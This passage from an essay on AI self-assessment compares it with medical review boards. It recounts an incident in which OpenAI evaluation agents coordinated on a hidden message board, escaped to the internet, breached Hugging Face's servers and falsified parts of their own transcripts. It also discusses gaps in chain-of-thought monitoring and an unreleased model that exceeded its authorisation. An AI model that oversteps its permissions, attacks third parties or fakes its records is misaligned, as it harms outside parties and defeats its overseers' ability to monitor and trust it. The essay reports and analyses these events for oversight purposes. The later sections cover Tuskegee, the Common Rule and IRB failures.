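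OpenAI's description of the main model changed after the first disclosure. In July the company called it a "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it described an internal research model that it had not intended to release. The difference matters for oversight because a pre-release model is on its way to the Safety Advisory Group, while a research model might never reach it. OpenAI's framework does cover some internal use, and requires protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High hacking ability. It is up to OpenAI to decide whether tens of thousands of agents taking a test count as a deployment. The company had foreseen the danger, warning in the same document that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other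 risk.

### The warnings in May and the restart in July

In late May, weeks before the breach, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 4 July heavy agent activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some evaluations. It fixed the faults it had found and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the following day and were inside Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

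OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The company could stop the evaluations, and did stop some, but the people in charge lacked information that colleagues had known since May. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the warnings to protect a launch, although OpenAI wrote the account. From the public evidence, the restart looks more like a failure of communication than a result of commercial pressure.

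Adding a stronger committee at the top may not fix self-assessment. The board committee can halt a release, but in July there was no release to halt, and the committee could not have acted on warnings that had not even reached the leaders handling the security investigation. An outside board that met before each launch would have had the same difficulty. OpenAI mentions neither the board committee nor the Safety Advisory Group in its public summary.

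A conflict of interest is easier to see in what OpenAI chose to monitor. The company already had a useful safeguard in automated systems that read its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It used these systems on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations, which were among its most hazardous activities. OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI had tuned monitors for its investigation to the kinds of behaviour that had occurred.

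Monitoring costs money and takes time. OpenAI's newer system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that decides how much of its own work to monitor has a financial reason to monitor less, and this can affect the decision even if everyone acts in good faith.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and later barred even its own researchers from using the main model. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its account of the incident on 26 August. The company said the work had caused significant cost and delay.

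These were real sacrifices, and they came after the harm. OpenAI also chose what to pause and what evidence would be enough to resume.

The company's new rules address the July restart more directly. They require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, by contrast, the evaluations resumed before anybody responsible understood what the agents had been doing.

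The rule applies inside OpenAI, however, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether staff follow it when a pause would be expensive.

### Three investigators and seven questions

After the attack, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reported that METR ideally wanted independent researchers to conduct these investigations, or at least review them. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

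The agreement set seven questions, nearly all about the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they concealed their actions or worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

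OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered. The official period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators therefore did not examine the warnings that staff missed in May, or the six days after 13 July in which agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. They could establish a great deal about how the models had behaved, but the public still had to rely on OpenAI for an account of the company's own conduct.

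The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts, records of what individual agents had thought and done, and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 others and a full copy of the message board, but the copy arrived late on the last day. Wijk and colleagues wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

They then sent OpenAI a proposal for more complete data, but said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling everything would take much longer. It invited them back for two days in early August, when they worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%.

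OpenAI collected a fuller set of transcripts and invited the investigators back in mid-August, bringing the total to six days over three visits. The new set had about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI had assembled the earlier transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion, but it picked these with a simple search that the investigators could check. The final collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

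The extra access led to a finding that the published report would have lacked if the investigation had ended after two days, as planned. On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases they saw were small and obvious tests, but people who oversee models by reading transcripts need to know that models can fake them.

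The investigators still could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators warned that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

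### Writing with the next invitation in mind

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. After OpenAI commented on several drafts, the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

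They acknowledged in a footnote that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions.

The investigators' motive was respectable, because the public will know less if a harsh report leads every developer to refuse the next investigation. But readers of their report cannot tell which passages would have been more critical if the investigators had not needed developers' goodwill. More disclosure or stricter rules about payment would not remove this pressure, because it comes from the developer's freedom to refuse. Investigators with a legal right to enter would not have to consider how a report might affect their chances of being invited back.

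The investigators also praised OpenAI. They described its staff as forthcoming during an unusually busy period and thought the broader data had greatly strengthened the report. They called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. Investigators who need future invitations have a reason to be generous, which makes their praise slightly less reliable. It is still credible because it refers to things OpenAI demonstrably did, such as sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice reopening an investigation that it could have let end.

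METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report (Fortune, 2026). They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. OpenAI later piloted embedded evaluation, a closer arrangement.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and Reuters relayed it in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

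The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it designed and ran the tests itself, then gave up a launch because of an unwelcome result. That decision counts against the view that a conflict of interest makes self-assessment worthless, though a conflict is only a risk of distorted judgement.

The case was also easier than some because safety and commercial interest largely favoured the same decision. Two months after its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI had found that a new model might also exceed its instructions. Ignoring the result would have been reckless, and customers do not want an agent that does things they have not authorised. The conflict is sharpest when a test result is ambiguous and the model would sell well, as in the earlier example of a model that solves 54 hacking tasks or 66 depending on how hard the testers try. The shelved launch also does not reveal who was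 responsible for the decision. The ordinary process may have worked, with the advisory group recommending the decision and executives agreeing, or the board committee, the last safeguard, may have had to insist.

One shelved model is also weak evidence of how often internal review catches dangerous ones. Suppose one developer trains five models with serious faults, shelves one and releases the other four, while another trains a single faulty model and shelves it. The first has caught 20% of its faulty models and the second has caught all of them, but until something goes wrong, the public sees only one cancelled launch in each case. A developer that often delays models quietly could also look worse than it is, because it gets no credit for those delays. To estimate the true rate, an outsider would have to examine the decisions that ended in approval and the test results behind them.

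Even a perfect record on releases would not cover models like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no launch to cancel in that case.

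## The medical review board: from the Tuskegee study to the federal rules

OpenAI's own committees rule on its models, and the outsiders who examined its work and Anthropic's did so at the companies' invitation. American medical researchers worked on similar terms until the 1970s, when Congress made review boards compulsory for much of their work. That law followed the scandal over the Tuskegee study, which five outside experts had reviewed in 1969. They met for an afternoon and let the study continue, although it was harming its subjects.

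### An afternoon in 1969

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following Black men with untreated syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, around the town of Tuskegee. The study covered 399 men with the disease and a comparison group of 201 without it. A government panel that investigated 40 years later found no written protocol and no evidence that the men had given informed consent (Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel, *Report on Charge I*, 1973). The treatments available in 1932 were toxic and could take up to two years, but researchers reported that year that 85% of treated patients at this stage of the disease had good outcomes, compared with 35% of untreated patients.

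The people running the study tried to keep some of the men from being treated. In the early 1940s the army called up some of the men, rejected them because of their blood tests, and expected them to get treatment. Officials gave the local draft board the names of 256 men and asked it to leave them off the list of draftees who needed treatment, and the board agreed. Penicillin was generally available by 1953, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. Most of the men got some treatment from other doctors, though the panel could not tell whether it was adequate.

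By 1968, Peter Buxtun, a former Public Health Service employee, and others had objected to the study. On 6 February 1969, the agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which by then ran the study, held a meeting to decide whether to end it. The five committee members were three medical professors, Alabama's state health officer, and a staff member of the Milbank Memorial Fund, a foundation that had paid for the burials of men in the study. One member, Sidney Olansky, had co-written an article on the study's first 20 years. Eleven of the agency's staff, including its director, also attended, but nobody represented the men in the study.

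The meeting lasted from 1:00 p.m. to 4:10 p.m. According to its summary, only seven men had died primarily of syphilis. Later estimates for the whole study range from at least 28 to more than 100. The committee considered treating all the survivors but worried that a reaction to the drugs could harm or kill men with heart or neurological disease. That was a real medical concern, and a good reason to examine each man and let him decide whether to be treated. The committee instead concluded that only men with signs of active disease needed treatment, and that there was still something to learn from the rest. It also concluded that nobody would ever repeat this type of study.

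The agency then won the support of local medical societies, according to the CDC's *Tuskegee timeline*. In 1970 an official in its venereal disease branch wrote that nothing learned from the study would prevent, find or cure a single case of infectious syphilis. The government ended the study only in 1972, after the national press reported it.

None of the five committee members worked for the agency, so the review was formally external. But they relied on the agency for their facts and treated the decision as a medical one. The 1973 panel criticised the committee for lacking lawyers and other people from outside medicine, and said that a review of three hours and ten minutes was too short for the issues involved.

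The government had also appointed the 1973 panel. According to SNAC's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel*, an official of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the Public Health Service, chose its members and announced their appointment in August 1972. The panel still called the study "ethically unjustified". It had months to work, while the earlier review had taken an afternoon. Its members included a theologian and a trade union leader, and the public was now watching. The two reviews differed much more in these respects than in who appointed them.

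### From the scandal to the Common Rule

President Nixon signed the National Research Act on 12 July 1974. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the successor to the department that ran the Tuskegee study, now writes that public outrage over the study led directly to the Act. The law required institutions that applied for Public Health Service research money to have an institutional review board. It also created a national commission to work out the ethical principles that should govern research on people. The commission included a professor of law and a professor of Christian ethics, so it was less exclusively medical than the 1969 committee.

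The commission met monthly for nearly four years. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979) published its conclusions, the *Belmont Report*, on 18 April 1979. The report sets out three principles and a practical application of each:

- **Respect for persons** means treating people as able to make their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. Researchers apply it by obtaining informed consent.
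- **Beneficence** means avoiding harm where possible and seeking a good balance of benefits over risks. It calls for a systematic assessment of both before a study begins.
- **Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. It governs how researchers choose their subjects.

The Tuskegee study violated all three principles of the Belmont Report. The men did not give informed consent, the researchers withheld an effective drug for little scientific return, and they drew their subjects entirely from a poor Black population.

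In 1991 a group of federal agencies adopted the same regulation on human research, which is why people call it the Common Rule. HHS amended its version in 2005, and the agencies published a comprehensive revision in 2017, according to the *Annotated Comparison of the Pre-2018 Common Rule with the Revised Common Rule*. Institutions generally had to comply with the revised version, usually called the 2018 Common Rule, from January 2019.

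The revision was partly an attempt to spend less time on studies that carry little risk. It widened the list of exempt research and ended compulsory annual reviews for many low-risk studies. Kusterbeck reports that at Department of Veterans Affairs facilities, the number of exempt studies rose by 259% between 2016 and 2024, while the number of protocols that needed continuing review fell by 44%. These figures show that boards had less work to do, but not whether they used the time to examine dangerous studies more carefully.

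The 2018 version was still in force in April 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the government has reduced some of the support and oversight around it. HHS closed its advisory committee on human research protections on 31 March 2025. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) reports that the committee's expert volunteers had recently produced guidance on subjects including artificial intelligence.

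HHS has also been changing the written promise of compliance that institutions give it. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for HHS, described the changes in its *February/March Newsletter* (2026) as a way to reduce unnecessary burdens. Institutions can no longer tick a box to let OHRP oversee all their research on people, whoever pays for it. A university can still apply the Common Rule to its privately funded studies, but OHRP will not check whether it does.

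### Who sits on a board and what it can do

*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the text of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that measures its waiting times to shorten them is usually not doing research in this sense. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or doing something to them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A chatbot therefore cannot be a human subject, though a person who tries one out for a study can be.

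Some research on people is exempt, including many anonymous surveys, studies of ordinary teaching methods and taste tests of wholesome food. Journalism, public health surveillance and authorised national security operations do not count as research under the rule.

A board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including at least one mainly concerned with science and at least one mainly concerned with nonscientific matters. At least one member must have no affiliation with the institution besides serving on the board, and no immediate family member who is affiliated with it. The same person can be both the non-scientist and the unaffiliated member. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

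These minimums are low. A five-member board can meet with three members present, as long as one is a non-scientist, and approve a study by two votes to one. The unaffiliated member need not attend, so two employees of a hospital can approve a study that will bring the hospital money. Their employment alone does not count as a conflicting interest, because most boards could hardly function if it did.

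A board's powers are much stronger than its guarantees of independence. It can approve a study, reject it or require changes. If it rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. It must review riskier studies at least once a year, and it can send someone to watch how researchers obtain consent. It can also suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

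One experienced board member can approve a minimal-risk study alone, but refusing it requires a meeting of the board. This saves time, though it makes approval easier than refusal.

The board's most important power comes from a short provision that bars the institution's leaders from approving a study the board has refused, though they can block one it has approved. A university president who disagrees with a refusal can ask the board to reconsider or help the researchers improve their plan. At OpenAI, by contrast, company leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

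The board must keep minutes that record its votes, the reasons for any refusal or required change, and a summary of the members' disagreements. Federal officials can inspect these records, but the rule does not require the board to publish them. A patient deciding whether to join a trial therefore usually cannot find out how close the vote was or why any members opposed the trial.

### One drug trial, criterion by criterion

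Suppose a company and a university hospital want to give a new arthritis drug to people for the first time, partly with a federal grant. They plan to test three doses on healthy volunteers, with a separate group of eight for each dose. In each group, six people will take the drug and two will take a placebo. Each of the 24 volunteers will spend three nights at the hospital and receive $3,000. The board can approve the trial only if the trial meets every applicable criterion in section 46.111 of the rule.

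The researchers must first minimise the risks. They plan to give everyone in a group the first dose on the same morning. The board can make them give the drug to one volunteer and wait a day before continuing, so that an unexpected reaction would harm one person instead of six. Such a reaction occurred in London in 2006, when six men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 minutes apart and all became critically ill.

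The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to the volunteers and the importance of the knowledge the trial may produce. Healthy volunteers cannot expect the drug to improve their health, and boards do not count payment as a benefit, since a sponsor could then justify almost any danger by paying more. The risks must therefore be justified by the knowledge the trial may produce.

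The board should ask how much researchers can learn from giving the drug to 18 people. If a side effect affects one person in 20 at every dose, the chance that none of the 18 has it is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. If it occurs only at the highest dose, which six people take, the chance of missing it is about 74%. Researchers can use the trial to detect very common harms and choose a dose for the next study, which may be enough to justify it. But the trial cannot show that the drug is safe, and the board can require researchers to state this in the consent form.

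The choice of volunteers must be fair. The recruiters want to advertise at a homeless shelter near the hospital, because people there are free to stay for three nights. A board would probably object that the people least likely to afford the drug would bear most of its early risks. It could require the researchers to recruit more widely and add safeguards for volunteers who badly need the money.

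The consent form has to begin with the information most likely to help someone decide, which here includes that nobody has ever taken the drug. It must also explain whether injured volunteers will get treatment or compensation, and that they can leave without penalty. The company plans to pay the $3,000 only to people who complete all three nights. Someone who feels ill on the second day would then have a strong reason to stay and say nothing. The board could insist that the company instead pay $1,000 for each night completed.

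Where appropriate, the plan must also provide for monitoring the data. The board would want to know who reads the blood tests before the next group takes a higher dose, and which results would stop the trial. In a larger trial, a data monitoring committee might do this work. The researchers must also protect the volunteers' privacy, for example by labelling blood samples with codes instead of names.

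After these changes, the board might approve the trial. The researchers then need its permission to change the plan, unless they have to remove an immediate hazard. If a volunteer in the second group ends up in intensive care, the researchers can stop giving the drug without waiting for the board to meet. They must promptly report what happened, and the board can suspend the trial.

The board doesn't run the tests itself and depends mainly on what the researchers tell it about the animal studies, the dose and any injuries, although it can decide that a project needs verification from other sources. A researcher who leaves out a worrying result from an animal study could get approval for a trial that a fully informed board would have refused. In this respect a board resembles an outside evaluator that works from a developer's own test results, but the board can withhold permission until the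 researchers answer its questions satisfactorily.

### The effects a board may not weigh

The arthritis drug might eventually be too expensive for most patients, or athletes might misuse it, but neither possibility is a reason for the board to refuse the trial. Under the rule, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the research risks it is responsible for reviewing.

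There is a good argument for this restriction. Board members can judge whether a volunteer might suffer liver damage, but they have no special ability to forecast how society will use a discovery. Without the restriction, a board could also block a study because its members disliked the policies that the findings might support. For example, a board that opposed welfare could reject a trial of cash payments to poor families, even if the families faced almost no risk.

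But the restriction applies only to harm. The board may count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour, even though much of that importance comes from how people will later use it. If scientists ask volunteers for blood samples to learn how a virus escapes the immune system, the board can consider the value of a future vaccine, but not the possibility that someone will use the results to make the virus more dangerous. It would focus on whether the volunteers understood the study and whether drawing their blood was safe.

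The US government does review some research for wider dangers, but separately from IRBs. A July 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal money for life sciences to check all such research for specified risks, including whether it could make a biological agent more harmful. The policy prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. Others that raise concern may go ahead only after review by the institution, the government and an independent body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). A virus study with human volunteers could therefore have to pass both an IRB review and this one.

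### Where the board gets its force

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. An institution must promise in writing to comply before it can receive federal support for non-exempt research on people. It must also normally certify that an IRB has approved each study, and the research may not begin until the agency has received this certification. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding, which would be a severe punishment for a large university.

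Drug companies often pay for their own trials, so this threat alone would not affect them. The FDA has separate rules for trials of experimental drugs and devices, and for studies that companies will submit when they apply to sell a product, as Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* explains. These rules also require a review board's approval, whoever pays for the research. The FDA can refuse to consider data from a trial that no board approved, so a company that skips review risks wasting the money it spent on the trial.

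The two systems do not match exactly. The FDA kept requiring continuing review in cases where the revised Common Rule had dropped it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019). The arthritis trial has federal funding and tests an experimental drug, so its researchers would have to follow both sets of rules.

The Common Rule already requires most studies that span several US institutions to rely on a single review board. In June 2026, the FDA was also planning a similar arrangement for industry trials, though BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that this would need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. If 30 hospitals are running the same trial, a single review saves a great deal of time and prevents boards from demanding contradictory changes. But if that board misses a danger, no other board is likely to catch it before volunteers at all 30 hospitals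 are exposed to it.

Some research falls outside both systems. A company that uses its own money to study how a new app affects its customers' moods may need no IRB approval under federal law if it doesn't plan to submit the results to the FDA. The same study at a university with a federal grant would probably need some form of review, unless it qualified for an exemption. The requirement depends on the funding and the product, even though the risk to participants may be identical.

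### Boards inside the institution and outside it

An American university or hospital often runs its own review board, appointing the members and paying the staff. Such a board knows the researchers and the local patients, which can help it notice problems, but it may hesitate to refuse a colleague's study or one that would bring in a large grant. An institution can instead rely on an outside board, including one run by a company that charges for reviews.

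In the United Kingdom, hospitals do not normally review their own trials. The Health Research Authority, a public body, runs the research ethics committees for the National Health Service in England and works with similar services in the rest of the country. It appoints the members, who are volunteers and include people from outside medicine and research. A committee can review a trial at a hospital where none of its members has any ties. Researchers need the committee's favourable opinion and the medicines regulator's approval before they begin a drug trial. The Authority also publishes summaries of the studies and the committees' opinions, so outsiders can see more of the process than the Common Rule guarantees.

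The British system largely removes the hospital's influence over its reviewers, but it does not separate them from the state. The Department of Health and Social Care funds both the Health Research Authority and a great deal of medical research. An independent-minded committee may still refuse a study that the government wants, but the structure protects it better against a hospital or a drug company than against ministers. This matters because Tuskegee was a government study. UK universities still use their own committees for much research outside the health service.

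The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, sets an international standard for such committees. The 2013 version required a committee to be independent of the researcher, the sponsor and any other undue influence. The October 2024 revision requires it to have the "independence and authority to resist undue influence" from researchers, sponsors or others. It also calls for the committee to have enough resources to do its job and at least one member of the general public.

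A hospital's own board may find the newer wording easier to satisfy, because it can claim to resist the hospital's influence without being separate from it. But the addition of "authority" makes the standard stricter in another way, because a committee would fail it if the hospital could ignore its refusals. US boards have that authority under the Common Rule. Their independence is harder to establish, because the rule requires only one member from outside the institution and lets the board vote without that member.

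## Where medical boards failed: the Coast sting and the Michigan checklist

A board with the power to forbid research can fail by allowing a dangerous study or by obstructing a safe one, and the American system has done both. In a sting that became public in 2009, a commercial review board approved a surgical trial of a device that did not exist. In 2007, a federal regulator's objections led Johns Hopkins University to suspend a hospital programme that had sharply reduced deadly infections.

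### A trial of an imaginary device

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, ran the sting. A House committee had been looking into review boards since 2007, when it learned that one board had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. BioWorld reported that Bart Stupak, the congressman leading the inquiry, wanted to know whether researchers were "IRB shopping", or choosing boards for their speed and low prices.

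Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how his investigators set up the sting. They invented a device to help women heal after surgery and a company whose address was a mailbox. They wrote a vague trial plan using material from the internet and forged a medical licence for the lead researcher. The device resembled several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices, which normally need approval from both the agency and a board before a trial can begin. The investigators then sent the plan to three independent boards, meaning boards outside the organisation whose research they review.

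Two of the boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and its manager later said she had worried that the device could cause sepsis. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark his incisions. Its members voted unanimously to reject the trial, and one member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

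The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, approved the trial unanimously. It asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The FDA's public database showed no such clearance, but Coast accepted the claim as a reason not to assess the risk any further, and it never saw the animal tests.

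Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told BioWorld that the board had no reason to doubt the study and that boards are not required to check applicants' credentials. This is a fair defence for missing the forged licence, which the other two boards also missed, but a poor one for approving the trial. Those boards believed the researcher was real and still saw that the trial was dangerous.

At the congressional hearing, critics pointed out that Coast had rejected only one of 356 proposals in five years. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because boards usually ask for changes instead of rejecting proposals. A board that had required fixes to hundreds of bad plans could have the same rejection rate as one that had approved them unchanged. The changes a board demands are more informative, and in this case Coast asked only for simpler wording.

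The sting also can't show how common such failures are. GAO chose three boards whose initial paperwork was relatively light, and even if it had picked them at random, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. But a sponsor who wants a lenient board needs to find only one. If one board in ten were lax and a sponsor could try ten of them, the sponsor would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. The FDA had considered making sponsors tell each new board about earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it saw too little evidence that shopping for boards was a problem.

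After the hearing, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new subjects into existing ones. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its work, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

GAO's investigators had also set up a fictitious board with no medical expertise. HHS gave it a registration number, and the investigators advertised it as "HHS approved" with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired about its services. HHS also accepted the fictitious device company's written promise to follow the Common Rule, in a form that named the fictitious board as its reviewer. Three employees handled about 600 such forms a month, and HHS officials told Kutz that they did not check whether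 the information was true. They said more checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because a fraud would probably come to light when the company applied for federal money. But one of the boards that rejected the device said the company's HHS approval number had made it look more credible.

### Boards that sponsors pay

A drug company that uses a commercial board usually chooses the board and pays it a fee for each review. The fee does not normally depend on the verdict, but the board still has a conflict of interest because it may lose the client's future trials to a competitor if it refuses too often or takes too long. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI took no fee, but they too had a reason to think about whether a developer would invite them back.

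Commercial boards reasonably argue that sponsors have reason to prefer a competent board, because a sponsor that spends years on a trial does not want the FDA to reject the data or a volunteer to die. Reputation matters too, and Coast lost all its business soon after its failure became public. But fear for its reputation can discipline a board only if outsiders learn about its mistakes. Coast's clients, who included researchers working for major drug companies, had apparently seen nothing wrong until Congress ordered a sting.

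These boards are also faster than boards inside institutions. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that, in a small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards inside institutions took about 18 weeks. Independent boards can pay their members and meet several times a week, while university boards rely largely on unpaid staff with other jobs. University boards also spend some of the extra time improving study designs, which may be useful even if it is not strictly their task.

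Sponsors have moved much of their work to independent boards, which are faster. These boards reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. The pandemic disrupted research at universities and hospitals, which may have exaggerated the end of this rise. Federal policy also encouraged the shift by requiring studies at many sites to use a single board, which favours organisations used to working that way.

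Two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the research that went to independent boards in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the research in the data. Both had grown by buying competitors with money from private equity firms, which generally aim to resell a business at a profit. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that an emphasis on profit or speed could distract such boards from the dangers to volunteers. Some people in the field also described benefits, including better-trained staff.

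The concentration makes it harder for sponsors to shop around, since one that dislikes a large company's verdict has few comparable alternatives. A company that reviews thousands of trials can also afford to lose a client. But if its standards slip, that affects a large part of American drug research at once.

The independent boards in GAO's sample had rules meant to keep financial interests from influencing their reviews. For example, some barred board members from owning shares in the company or kept the people who seek new business out of board meetings. These precautions are sensible but voluntary. Neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's regulations require a board to manage the conflicts of the organisation that runs it. Experts also told GAO there was little evidence that such practices lead to better decisions.

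Moving the work back to universities would not remove the problem, because universities earn money from the trials they host. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, members of academic boards answered questions about their ties to industry. Of those who reported having had a conflict of interest, 25% had voted on the study concerned, which the rules forbid.

### How often anyone checks the boards

Two federal agencies inspect review boards. The FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, covering about 13% of the organisations it oversees. OHRP, which enforces the Common Rule, averaged about seven a year, and fewer than half of those were routine. It aims for three or four routine inspections a year. More than 1,600 organisations run boards under its authority, so at four a year, inspecting each one once would take about 400 years.

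OHRP told GAO that its inspections are more thorough than the FDA's, and that it resolves many complaints without an inspection. It also said that recent inspections had revealed no major systemic problems. GAO replied that this might be because OHRP had done so few. Until 2018, OHRP was unsure whether it had the authority to inspect independent boards routinely. It completed its first such inspection in 2022 and found violations.

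The FDA found serious violations in 4% of its inspections overall and in 7% of its inspections of independent boards. The most common problems in its warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Nobody can review a decision without such records, but a board can also document a bad decision well, as Coast did in minutes that showed exactly how it had gone wrong.

Inspectors can find more when they examine the substance of a board's decision. From 2004 to 2009, researchers at 22 sites tested higher and lower oxygen levels in premature babies. Babies in the lower-oxygen group were less likely to have an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more likely to die. OHRP began investigating the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in 2011 and concluded in 2013 that the university's board had approved consent forms that did not warn parents of these foreseeable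 risks. OHRP then suspended enforcement until it could write guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk. The guidance was still unfinished in January 2023.

GAO's criticism has led to some changes. In 2024 the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting all boards that often would take more than 300 routine visits a year, about three times as many as it has the resources for. OHRP has been slower. By December 2025 it was still working on a method for choosing which boards to visit, and it told GAO that staff cuts were holding it back.

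### Jesse Gelsinger and the conflict outside the board

An independent, well-inspected board would still have left one important conflict of interest in place. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. He had a mild form of an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. The researchers were testing whether the treatment was safe and did not expect it to cure him.

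James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company called Genovo, which paid for part of the institute's work in return for rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both held shares in Genovo, so both stood to gain if the therapy succeeded. The university had examined the arrangement and allowed it with restrictions, and the consent form disclosed the financial interest to volunteers.

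The FDA later found that the researchers had infused Gelsinger even though his ammonia level the day before was above the trial's limit. They had also failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. In 2005 the university paid more than $500,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

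Nobody proved that money caused any of these lapses, and researchers with no shares can also become too attached to a project. A review board has to approve the consent form, so it could have caught that omission if it knew about the monkeys. But it had little control over the other two lapses, because it relied on the researchers to respect the trial's limits and report side effects. Even an independent reviewer may receive a distorted account if the people producing the evidence have a strong interest in favorable results. Disclosing the conflict didn't solve this, because a volunteer who knows about a researcher's shares still can't check the researcher's data.

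### A checklist that needed permission

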